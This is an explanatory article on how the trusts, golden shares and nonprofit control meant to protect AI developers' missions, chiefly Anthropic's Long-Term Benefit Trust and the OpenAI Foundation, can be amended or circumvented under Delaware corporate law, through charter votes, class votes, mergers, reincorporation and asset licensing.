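# Changing the trusts and special shares that protect an AI developer's mission

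## What mission-protecting shares and trusts are

Some AI developers have given a separate body legal power over the company so that investors alone cannot turn it away from its stated mission. This body, or guardian, is a trust, nonprofit or similar entity that holds its power to protect the mission and has no duty to maximise investors' returns. It usually acts through special shares that carry the right to choose directors or block certain decisions. Anthropic's guardian is a trust, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation.

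How well a guardian protects a company's mission depends on who can remove or change it. If stockholders can abolish the guardian by an ordinary vote, it protects the mission only as long as they agree with it. But if nobody can remove it, the company has no remedy when the guardian turns out to be foolish or badly designed. When Anthropic published the details of its trust in 2023, it did not want the arrangement to be easy to undo, but it also doubted that anyone gets such a design right at the first attempt. It therefore included a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders (a threshold higher than a simple majority) change the trust without the trustees' consent. An outsider assessing the trust needs to know who can change it, by what vote, and whether anyone else could stop them.

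### Stockholders, directors and managers

Three groups share power in an ordinary corporation. Stockholders own the shares and elect the directors. The directors, who make up the board, choose the chief executive and oversee major decisions. The chief executive and other managers hire the staff and run the business day to day.

Directors are accountable to stockholders, who can remove them or sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on the company's behalf. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, which ties their own money to the share price. Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders, and not customers, employees or the general public, have the right to elect, remove or sue directors. A director who votes against releasing a profitable but dangerous product must therefore answer to the people who would have earned the profit.

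A company's charter and bylaws set most of the rules. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state, and it fixes the classes of stock and their rights. The bylaws are internal rules on matters such as meetings, notices and officers. Boards can usually amend bylaws by themselves, and the charter prevails where the two conflict, so a protection in the charter is normally harder to remove than one in the bylaws. Other terms may be in a trust agreement or a private contract that the public never sees. A protective clause is a term in any of these documents that gives the guardian its power or restricts changes to that power.

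The timing of such a clause also matters. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary on Anthropic's stock listing, advises founders to write their control into the charter before the company first sells shares to the public. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add it seven years afterwards and are now defending the attempt in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes. The advice probably holds for guardians too, because investors accept the existing charter when they buy stock but have something to lose if it changes later.

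A class of stock is a set of shares with identical rights. A company can have several classes, and its charter can separate the right to a share of the money from the right to vote. Anthropic's Class A, the stock that the public buys, has both. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the company's Class N has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one, and that it belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Founders hold the extra votes in most such companies. A guardian differs in that its holder's job is to look after something other than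 the investors' money.

### Why public benefit status leaves outsiders with little control

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes all three from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

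This lets the board of a PBC hold back a model on safety grounds and defend the decision as part of its job. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. But the board is not accountable to the public. It can weigh the three interests, side with investors every time, and face no vote or lawsuit from anyone its decisions harmed. Stockholders can also vote to give up PBC status, which is a term of the charter.

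Anthropic reached much the same view of the PBC form, and based its case for a guardian on externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but someone harmed by a stranger using the company's product can't. Anthropic argued that the larger these externalities are, the worse the default rules of company law serve people who have no contract with the company, and that AI may produce larger ones than any earlier technology. Governments are normally responsible for dealing with externalities such as pollution, but Anthropic said in 2023 that laws and social norms had not caught up with AI. This is a reasonable argument for having some check, but it doesn't show that trustees will make good decisions. Anthropic itself called the trust an experiment that it was not ready to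 hold up as an example.

PBC status has one advantage in that it can outlast the guardian. Anthropic's October 2026 filing provides for the possibility that its trust's special stock falls to somebody with no commitment to the mission. Even then, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors would have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose. But the public would have lost the only body with both the power to replace the directors and a reason to do so on its behalf.

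### Golden shares, purpose trusts and nonprofit control

A golden share has little or no economic value but carries special power, such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. Governments made golden shares familiar by keeping them in state companies they privatised. Any corporation can create one by adding a class of stock to its charter. Anybody can hold a golden share, so the label means little unless one also knows who the holder is and what obligations the holder has.

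One possible holder is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court if they misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to it, but Delaware law lets the trust's founding document name someone who can. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic's 2023 agreement named the company itself and groups of stockholders that had held enough of the company for long enough. The three were outside counsel to Anthropic and helped draft the arrangement, and they presented this right to enforce the trust as a way to keep independent trustees accountable. The right did that, but it also gave that power to the parties the trust exists to restrain, and not to members of the public who thought the trustees too timid.

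Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust holding a golden share. Since the company's stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the LTBT has held a single share of Class T stock that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share has no economic rights and no expiry date. Lichtenberg counted four trustees in October, with a fifth seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A second single share, Class F, gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's filing also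 describes the founders as stewards of the mission, but unlike the trustees, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, though each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake.

Nonprofit control is the other common form. A nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits, and its board must use its assets for the purpose it was set up to serve. It can still own stock in an ordinary business, including stock that lets it choose the directors. State attorneys general also supervise charitable nonprofits. Morley and colleagues included no such public official when they described who can enforce Anthropic's trust.

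OpenAI took this form because it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a business later. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, which became a PBC in a restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, OpenAI Class N. (Anthropic's Class N is unrelated non-voting stock held by its business partners.) After the restructuring, the Foundation also held an ordinary financial stake of about 26%. Its charitable budget therefore grows with OpenAI Group's value, whereas Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic.

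Most other AI developers have no guardian. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are conventional corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Like a guardian, these founders can keep outside investors from redirecting the company, but they have no legal obligation to a mission and may change their minds.

### Three powers a guardian may hold

A guardian may have one of three separate powers over a company without having the others. Press accounts tend to use the word "controls" for all three.

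The power to choose directors gives only indirect control over a company. Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit pointed out. They would have to remove some of the Class T directors, find replacements who shared their view, and wait for the new board majority to act. The trustees also do not set strategy or run the company, according to *Anthropic*, Libnanews' account of the final prospectus.

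The strength of an appointment right depends on its wording. A guardian with the right to elect four directors loses its majority if the board grows from seven seats to nine. Libnanews reports that Anthropic's Class T directors make up a majority of the authorised seats, a stronger formula because it still holds if the board grows. But the right helps only if the trustees use it. On 7 October 2026 loops (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by other stockholders, and one trust seat empty since May (*Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust was therefore one director short of the majority it was entitled to, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

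A veto over listed acts is more direct. The charter or a contract lists acts, such as a merger or a sale of the main technology, that the company may not carry out without the guardian's consent. The guardian cannot use the veto to make the company do anything or to block acts that are not on the list.

A right to advance notice does not let a trust block an action. The "protective provisions" that Anthropic described in 2023 entitled the trust to notice of certain major actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, reports that an earlier version of the charter required the company to give the trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. Its author would have preferred a threshold of 2% but admitted not knowing what drawbacks that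 would have. Trustees who object to a deal must work through the board, and five days is not long to do that.

The third power is to approve or refuse changes to the guardian's own rights. The other two powers depend on it, because without it, stockholders who dislike the directors a guardian chooses can amend the charter to remove its power to choose them. Guardians usually get this power through a class vote, which means that a change fails unless the holders of one class of stock approve it in a separate vote. If the guardian is the only holder of that class, it can block the change alone.

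Before the listing, a reader with only Anthropic's charter would have thought that the trust could not be dismantled without its trustees' consent. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust itself chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not strip the holder of power in the meantime. loops read the September 2026 charter similarly and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Neither post is a legal opinion, but both fit the text they cite. Yet Anthropic had announced in 2023 that a failsafe existed, and Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used one set of amendment rules, which included amendment by a stockholder supermajority. loops inferred that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public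 at the time.

### The order of the checks

For that reason, an inquiry into any guardian should start by finding all the documents that set the rules: the charter, the bylaws, the trust agreement or the nonprofit's own governing documents, and any contract that one of these mentions. Without all of them, it's impossible to know which votes a change requires.

The next step is to work out who holds each class of stock whose approval is needed, and whether a few people hold enough of several classes to act together. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects most of the board, and public investors cannot outvote it. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded from the October 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

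Then one should look for ways around the protection, because people who lack the votes to amend a clause may be able to make it useless without changing it, for instance by moving the valuable technology into another company. Finally, one should identify any outside reviewer, such as a court, an attorney general or a regulator, and establish what that reviewer could block. This step comes last because a reviewer may have authority over one route and none over another. For example, an official who must approve a charter amendment may have no power over a contract that achieves the same result.

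## Reading the documents to find who can make a change

The charter is the easiest of these documents to find. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations, so they must file their charters and every amendment with the state, where anyone can order a copy. Private companies usually don't publish their bylaws, trust agreements, voting agreements among stockholders, or investor agreements, which give particular investors rights against the company. Many of these documents become public when a company lists its stock, because US securities rules require listed companies to publish their bylaws and important contracts.

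| Document | Usually public? | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Yes | The board and the stockholders together |
| Bylaws | After a listing | The stockholders, and the board if the charter allows it |
| Trust agreement | Seldom before a listing | Whoever its amendment clause names |
| Voting or investor agreement | Seldom before a listing | The parties who signed it |
| Agreement with a public official | Often | The company and the official |

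A stockholder can see more documents than the public can. Section 220, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, lets a stockholder demand the charter, the bylaws, any agreement that either incorporates by reference, and certain contracts between the company and its stockholders. The demand must be under oath and have a purpose reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery. A stockholder can therefore demand a trust agreement if the charter incorporates it by reference, but a passing mention is probably not enough. The company may also impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions, so a stockholder who reads the agreement may not be allowed to share its contents.

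The charter takes priority over the bylaws under section 109, in the Delaware Code's *Formation*, and over contracts with stockholders under section 122(18), in the Code's *Powers*. A company may promise its stockholders that it will not do something, or will not do it without a named person's consent, but nobody can enforce the promise against the company to the extent that it contradicts the charter. If the charter merely allows the board to do something, a contract can take that option away without contradicting the charter.

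Investor agreements can therefore create vetoes that don't appear in the charter. According to a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, quoted in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, these agreements commonly let investors nominate directors and give some investors a veto over decisions such as firing the chief executive, selling control of the company or entering a new line of business.

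An agreement with a public official falls outside this ranking, because a charter amendment could be valid under company law and still break a promise the company made to an attorney general. Officials often announce these agreements. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement, published by Delaware News (2025), describing a long negotiation after which OpenAI committed to a structure that puts safety and security first. Outsiders can learn from the announcement that an agreement exists, but they need to read the agreement itself to find out what the company may change and whether it must ask first.

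### How a charter amendment passes

The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* (Section 242) sets the default procedure. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The company then gives the stockholders 10 to 60 days' notice of a meeting, where they vote. If the amendment passes, the company files it with the state, and it takes effect.

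Under section 242(b)(1), an amendment needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, not just a majority of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Where some shares carry more votes than others, the majority under the Delaware Code is based on votes instead of shares, so a founder's share with ten votes counts ten times as much as a share with one.

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text on corporate law, stresses that only the board can start an amendment and that stockholders cannot pass one against the board's will. The board's resolution can also reserve a right to abandon the amendment after the stockholders approve it.

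The board's role considerably protects a guardian that elects most of the directors, because investors might have enough votes to strip the guardian of its rights and still have no way to put the question on a ballot. But directors must use their own judgment and may come to favor the amendment, and a guardian that has left seats empty may not have a majority. A guardian therefore also needs a vote of its own.

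### When the guardian's class votes separately

Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives the holders of a class a separate vote on three kinds of amendment: a change in the number of shares the company may issue in that class, a change in the shares' par value (a nominal figure that rarely matters now), and a change that adversely affects the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". The holders get this vote even if the charter gives them no other vote. The last kind matters most to a guardian with a golden share. If the charter gives the holder of Class T the right to elect four directors, an amendment that cuts the number to two needs Class T's approval.

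The Fox and Snap litigation limited this right. In 2022 Fox, the media company, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, amended their charters to shield officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Holders of non-voting Class A stock argued that the change took away their power to sue those officers and so required a class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in January 2024. According to Justia's summary of *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, the court reasoned that the ability to sue was a general right of stockholders, not a power the charter had given to Class A. According to JD Supra, the court took "powers" to mean class-based rights stated in the charter or incorporated into it through the corporate statute.

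This limit looks fairly settled. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court holds that separate class vote was not required* notes that the lower court relied on two older decisions, *Dickey Clay* and *Orban*. According to a passage from the opinion in *Officer Exculpation* (2024), the stockholders did not ask the Supreme Court to overrule the precedents. A future litigant could still ask, but anyone drafting a guardian's rights today should assume that the limit will hold.

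A guardian's rights are much safer in the charter, attached to its own class of stock, than anywhere else. Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, requires a class's voting powers and special rights to appear in the charter or in the board resolution that issues the stock. If a right appears only in a side contract, an amendment that weakens it probably doesn't trigger a class vote. Not every amendment that weakens a guardian triggers one either. If the stockholders enlarge the board, a guardian with a fixed number of seats can lose its majority, but the company could argue that the rights of the guardian's class haven't changed.

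A drafter can close this gap by giving the guardian's class an express right to approve any change in the size of the board. That right would be a power of the class, so stockholders could not repeal it without the class's consent. This conclusion seems to follow from the reasoning in the Fox and Snap case, although that case did not involve a guardian.

The statute also lets a charter remove part of the class vote. Under an opt-out that many companies use for their ordinary stock, a majority of all the voting stock can change the number of shares that the company may issue in a class (the authorised shares) without that class's separate approval. If the opt-out covered a guardian's class, the stockholders could raise the number of authorised shares from one to ten. If the board then issued the other nine to somebody else, the new holder would outvote the guardian within the class. Anyone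 reading a charter should check that the opt-out does not extend to the guardian's stock.

### What a supermajority clause protects

A charter may require a higher vote than the statute does, whether from the stockholders, one class or the directors. Section 242(b)(4) requires the same higher vote to alter or repeal such a clause. If the charter requires a 75% vote to change the guardian's rights, for example, removing that requirement also takes 75%. Otherwise, a bare majority could delete the requirement and then change the rights by an ordinary majority.

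Adding a supermajority clause is easier than removing one, because section 242 sets no higher vote for adding it. A company can adopt an 85% requirement with just over 50% of the votes and then need 85% to remove it. Founders who still have a majority can use this to protect a mission or, equally well, their own jobs. In either case, a later majority that regrets the clause can't remove it with less than 85% of the votes.

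The higher vote applies only to the matters that the clause lists, and drafters can miss one, so the list matters as much as the percentage. A charter might require 75% to change the guardian's right to elect directors but let the default majority change the company's purpose. If the board proposed it, stockholders could then abandon the mission that the guardian was there to protect by a vote of 50% plus one.

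### Bylaws and written consent

The Delaware Code lets stockholders change the bylaws and allows the charter to give directors the same power, in which case either group can act without the other. Unless the charter or bylaws set a different rule, a stockholder meeting needs a quorum of more than half the voting power, and a proposal passes with a majority of the votes present. If 100 million votes are outstanding, a meeting with just over 50 million present could change a bylaw with just over 25 million. A charter amendment would need at least 50,000,001.

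This matters when a charter doesn't cover a situation. Suppose a guardian elects four directors and one resigns. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the Delaware Code allows the remaining directors whom the guardian elected to fill the seat. A new bylaw could give that choice to the whole board instead. The guardian could argue that the bylaw contradicts its right in the charter to elect those directors, and it might well win, but one more sentence in the charter would have prevented the dispute.

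Section 228 also lets stockholders act without a meeting, by signing written consents, unless the charter forbids it. They need as many votes as they would at a meeting every stockholder attended, so the 25 million votes that might pass a bylaw at a poorly attended meeting would not be enough. But they need not warn anyone first, and afterwards the company only has to give prompt notice to the stockholders who did not sign, not the public. The board must still approve a charter amendment, but written consent lets a few large holders who agree with the board complete one within days, before opponents have organised.

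Some of those holders may have to vote together. Section 218 permits stockholders to sign an agreement on how they will vote their shares, so it is a mistake to count the signatories as independent. If the founders and employees have agreed to vote as one group, their votes should be counted together even though the charter treats them as separate classes.

### Why a strong charter can have a weak trust behind it

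A class vote belongs to whoever holds the stock. When a trust holds the stock, the Delaware Code gives the vote to the trustees, so control of the class vote depends on who can choose, instruct or replace them. The trust agreement specifies who has these powers.

A trust agreement's amendment clause is normally the place to start, since no single statutory procedure, like section 242 for charters, governs every change to the agreement. The clause may give the power to amend to the trustees, the person or company that created the trust, outsiders such as the company's stockholders, or some combination of them. If the clause is missing or unclear, who can change the agreement depends on the governing state's trust law, and the parties may need to go to court. Courts can also modify some trusts in limited circumstances, such as when the original purpose has become impossible to achieve.

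Suppose a charter gives Class T, which the trust holds, the right to elect most of the directors and forbids any change to that right without Class T's approval. Suppose also that holders of 75% of the company's voting stock can amend the trust agreement. Those stockholders need the trustees' consent to change Class T's right in the charter, but they can amend the trust agreement to give themselves the power to appoint trustees. They can then appoint trustees who will approve the charter amendment or elect the directors the stockholders want. The trust would lose its independence without any violation of the charter.

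The board might have no say in changing the trust agreement. Section 242 requires a board resolution to amend the charter, but not to amend a trust agreement. Unless the agreement gives the directors a role, the stockholders could avoid both of the guardian's main defences, its friendly majority on the board and its class vote.

An outsider reading a trust agreement should look beyond the amendment clause. A power to remove trustees may be as useful as a power to amend, and so may a power to end the trust, depending on who then receives the special share. The charter may help by restricting who can hold that share. Its terms can also depend on outside events, such as a decision by a named body, if it clearly states how those events affect them. A company could use this to make the guardian's rights lapse when stockholders take a vote under the trust agreement. Readers of the charter would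 then at least know that there is a way around the guardian.

Who can make a change also depends on how the trustees vote among themselves. Where several trustees hold stock in their names, the Delaware Code lets a majority of those who vote bind the rest, and if only one votes, that vote binds them all. If they split evenly, each side may vote a proportionate part of the stock, or any of the trustees may ask a court to appoint an extra person to break the tie. A trust agreement can replace these rules if the company receives written notice and a copy. Without such terms, a trust with four trustees could split evenly and fail to cast a clear vote.

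### How a company leaves public benefit status

A Delaware PBC gives up its status by amending its charter to delete the public benefit provisions. Section 361, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, applies ordinary corporate law to PBCs except where the PBC provisions differ, and those provisions now require no special vote to leave. So the board proposes the deletion, and a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it.

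Until 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to give up that status, which is more than the law requires now. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section 363 with the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required". In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the same section has a new heading and covers only nonprofit corporations. A company can restore the old protection by writing a vote of two-thirds or more into its charter. If it has not done so, descriptions of PBC status from before 2020 overstate how firmly that status binds the company.

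A guardian does not automatically get a class vote on a change to the company's public purpose. After the Fox and Snap decision, that purpose looks more like a feature of the whole company than a right of the guardian's stock. A guardian that elects most of the board can rely on its directors not to propose the change, but only while they agree with the guardian. To be sure of a veto, the guardian needs an express right in the charter.

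Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit status without publicity in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. He had founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a status similar to Delaware's PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits CNBC with breaking the news in 2025, from records that xAI had filed with Nevada's secretary of state.

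The filing was public for that whole period, but few outsiders had a reason to look for it. Nevada has its own statute, so the case doesn't show how many votes a Delaware company would need. It does show that a press report from a company's founding, or the company's own description of itself, can be out of date. Checking is simple in Delaware, because a PBC must identify itself as one in the heading of its charter. An outsider who wants to know whether a company is still a PBC should periodically order its latest charter from the state.

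### Counting the votes in an invented company

Suppose a company has 100 million votes outstanding, of which the founders have 20 million, the staff 15 million and outside investors 65 million. Assume also that everyone votes, each group votes as a bloc, and the board has agreed to propose the amendment.

| Votes required | Who can pass the amendment | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Investors alone | Investors |
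| At least 75% | Investors with either the founders or the staff | Investors, or founders and staff together |
| At least 85% | Investors with the founders | Investors, or founders alone |

At the default majority, the founders and staff cannot stop an amendment, even together. At 75% they can stop one together but not alone, because the investors need only 10 million more votes and either group can supply them. At 85% the founders can stop an amendment alone. The staff, with 15 million votes, still cannot, because the investors and founders together have exactly the 85 million votes needed to pass it.

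That last result changes if the clause requires "more than" 85% instead of "at least" 85%. The investors and founders then fall one vote short, and the staff can also block the amendment alone. A clause may also exclude some holders from the count. If it requires 75% of the votes that the founders do not hold, the total falls to 80 million and the target to 60 million. The investors, with 65 million, can then pass the amendment alone, so a 75% requirement that sounds strict may give the staff no protection.

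Absent voters also change the result. Suppose that 20 million of the investors' votes go unused, which could easily happen in a listed company with many small stockholders. The other investors have 45 million votes and can no longer pass an ordinary amendment alone. An 85% amendment becomes impossible, because at most 80 million votes can be cast for it. If the clause counted only votes cast, the remaining investors would have 45 million out of 80 million and could pass an ordinary amendment alone.

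The groups' shares of the vote will also change. If the company issues 40 million new votes and investors buy them all, the investors will have 105 million out of 140 million, or exactly 75%, and can pass a 75% amendment alone. The founders also lose their veto at 85%, because the investors and staff together have almost 86%. The company may first need to amend the charter to authorise more shares, but this can be fairly easy for a class listed on a stock exchange. Section 242(d) lets the amendment pass if more votes are cast for it than against, unless the charter expressly requires otherwise. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 2026, narrowed that exception, so a charter does not exclude the easier rule merely by opting out of separate class votes on share numbers.

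Sales by the founders can have a similar effect. Suppose their 20 million votes come from 2 million shares with ten votes each, and each share drops to one vote when a founder sells it. If they sell everything to outside investors, the company has 82 million votes left and the investors have 67 million of them, or nearly 82%. The investors can now meet on their own a threshold that once required the founders' or the staff's agreement, even though nobody has amended the charter.

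Suppose the company also has a guardian, which holds one share of a special class. The share has no vote on ordinary matters, but the charter gives it the right to elect most of the directors. An amendment to remove that right needs a board resolution, the required percentage of the 100 million votes and the guardian's approval in a class vote. The founders, staff and investors cannot pass it without the guardian, even if they all agree. The guardian can't amend the charter without the stockholders either. It has no vote on amendments that do not affect its class, such as dropping PBC status, unless the charter gives it one.

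Finally, suppose the trust agreement allows 75% of the stockholders' votes to replace the trustees. The investors and staff, with 80 million votes between them, can then appoint trustees who will approve the amendment, and neither the founders nor the guardian's existing trustees can stop them. The charter requires the guardian's consent, but in practice the investors need only 10 million more votes to remove the guardian's protection.

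## Ways to defeat the protection without amending it

A guardian can lose its power even if nobody amends the charter or the trust agreement. Delaware law offers several other procedures that can have much the same effect as an amendment, each with its own voting rules. Under a doctrine called independent legal significance, a company that follows the rules of one procedure doesn't have to meet the rules of another that would produce the same result. A clause that restricts only amendments therefore doesn't block the other procedures.

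### Merging into a company with a different charter

In a merger, two companies combine and one survives. The boards approve an agreement that names the survivor and sets out its charter and what each class of stockholders will receive. The stockholders then vote on the agreement. The survivor can be an empty subsidiary that the company created the day before. If the company merges into that subsidiary, its old charter lapses, along with every protective clause in it, and the guardian's special share may be converted into an ordinary share or a small sum of money. The merger statute does not itself give each class a separate vote.

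Avatex tried something like this with its preferred stock, which ranked ahead of its common stock for payment. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the company set up a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Xetava would then take the name Avatex, and the preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of its common stock. They objected because they believed the preferred stock held all of the company's value. The First Series of preferred stock had a clause requiring two-thirds of its holders to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

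Avatex argued that the clause applied only if Avatex survived the merger with an altered charter. The court disagreed and held that the merger needed the First Series' consent, largely because the clause included the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, the old companies form a new one and all their charters lapse, so a clause that mentions consolidation must also cover a charter that disappears. Avatex's Series A preferred stock had a clause that covered amendments but did not mention mergers or consolidations, and the court said that such a clause gives no class vote in a merger.

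Those words were also missing in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989). Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to complete the takeover by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would exchange Warner preferred stock held by a company that Chris-Craft controlled for Time preferred stock. That company claimed the right to a class vote because the merger would change Warner's charter to its disadvantage. Warner conceded for the sake of argument that the exchange would harm the Chris-Craft company, and still won. The court reasoned that the harm came from the exchange of stock, which the merger statute allows, and that the charter amendment was only an administrative change that followed from it.

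Even the Avatex wording may be too narrow for a guardian. The First Series holders accepted having no class vote on a merger that cashed them out. An investor can accept that if the price is high enough. But a company could cash out a golden share for almost nothing, and the guardian would lose the powers attached to it. A class vote on any merger, the broadest clause the court described, would be safer.

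The clause should also give the guardian a right to vote as well as a right to consent. A parent company that owns at least 90% of a subsidiary's voting stock can usually absorb it through a "short-form" merger, without a stockholder vote. Potter Anderson's *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc* describes a 2008 case in which preferred stockholders had a contractual right to approve a merger. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not a right to vote, so the parent could use a short-form merger.

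The main warning sign is a merger between a company and its own new subsidiary. Companies also do this for harmless reasons, such as setting up a holding company, so an outsider should compare the surviving company's charter with the old one before concluding that the merger was meant to defeat the protection.

### Reincorporating in another state

A Delaware company can also exchange its charter for one from another state. *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2024) describes how the Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, planned to do this through a conversion, which turns a Delaware corporation into a Nevada one without a merger. The company's Delaware charter required a 66⅔% vote for certain amendments. A stockholder argued that the conversion needed the same vote because it would replace the whole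 charter.

In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a simple majority was enough because the clause did not mention conversions. Earlier cases had made clear for decades which words to use, so the court treated the omission as deliberate. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, according to a summary of the case, so he needed very little other support. The higher threshold would have required almost 18 percentage points beyond his own votes. Weinstein and colleagues advise drafters to extend a special vote to changes made by "merger, consolidation, conversion, or otherwise". A clause giving a guardian a class vote needs the same words.

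The Trade Desk ruling left open whether a stockholder could still challenge the move as unfair. A few months later, in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), Delaware's Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Delaware Supreme Court Overturns Tripadvisor Decision, Providing a Clearer Path for Reincorporation*, explain that Tripadvisor's board wanted to reincorporate the company in Nevada, where directors may be harder to sue. Very few other stockholders supported the proposal, and it passed only because Gregory Maffei, who held 43% of the voting power, did.

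The lower court had applied "entire fairness", a strict test of both the terms of a transaction and the process behind it. The Supreme Court instead applied the business judgment rule, under which courts normally defer to directors who have no serious conflict of interest. It considered protection from hypothetical future lawsuits too speculative to count as a special benefit to Maffei or the directors. The result could be different if a company moved while a lawsuit was pending or threatened, or with a particular transaction in mind.

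*Maffei* concerned stockholders' ability to sue, not the loss of a special share. A guardian could argue that losing its right to elect directors is a concrete harm, and a court might agree. But the guardian would have to sue to find out, and a class vote on conversions would make the lawsuit unnecessary.

Few companies have done this. Weinstein and colleagues counted eight Delaware corporations that moved to other states between 2021 and late 2024, all with a controlling stockholder. This makes sense because a stockholder with nearly half the votes can almost decide the question alone. An outsider can look for a proxy statement (the document that tells stockholders what they will vote on) that proposes a conversion. An earlier sign is a clause, written before the company lists its stock, that makes a later move easier.

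### Selling or licensing what makes the company valuable

The company can also keep its charter and guardian in place while transferring the valuable parts of its business to another company. Delaware law requires a stockholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but it does not give the guardian's class a separate vote. In *Hariton v. Arco Elec., Inc.* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat an asset sale as a merger, even though the two can produce the same result. A guardian therefore can't rely on a right over mergers to stop an asset sale.

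A licence is easier still, because the company continues to own the technology. In March 2024, Microsoft took a licence to Inflection's technology and hired two of its three founders and almost all of its team. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, was a public benefit corporation. Inflection AI's *An Inflection point* said the company had chosen this form because the moment called for a "responsible, safety-first approach".

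The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal and published the main terms in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Besides making the job offers, Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and enlarged an existing line of credit. Inflection and its investors agreed not to sue Microsoft over the hiring. Some departing staff would also give Inflection technical support for a time.

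The price is less certain, because the CMA removed the sums from its public version. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) attributed the $650 million to one person familiar with the deal. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, broke this down into about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver of legal claims. An insider cited in Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* gave a much higher figure for the whole deal.

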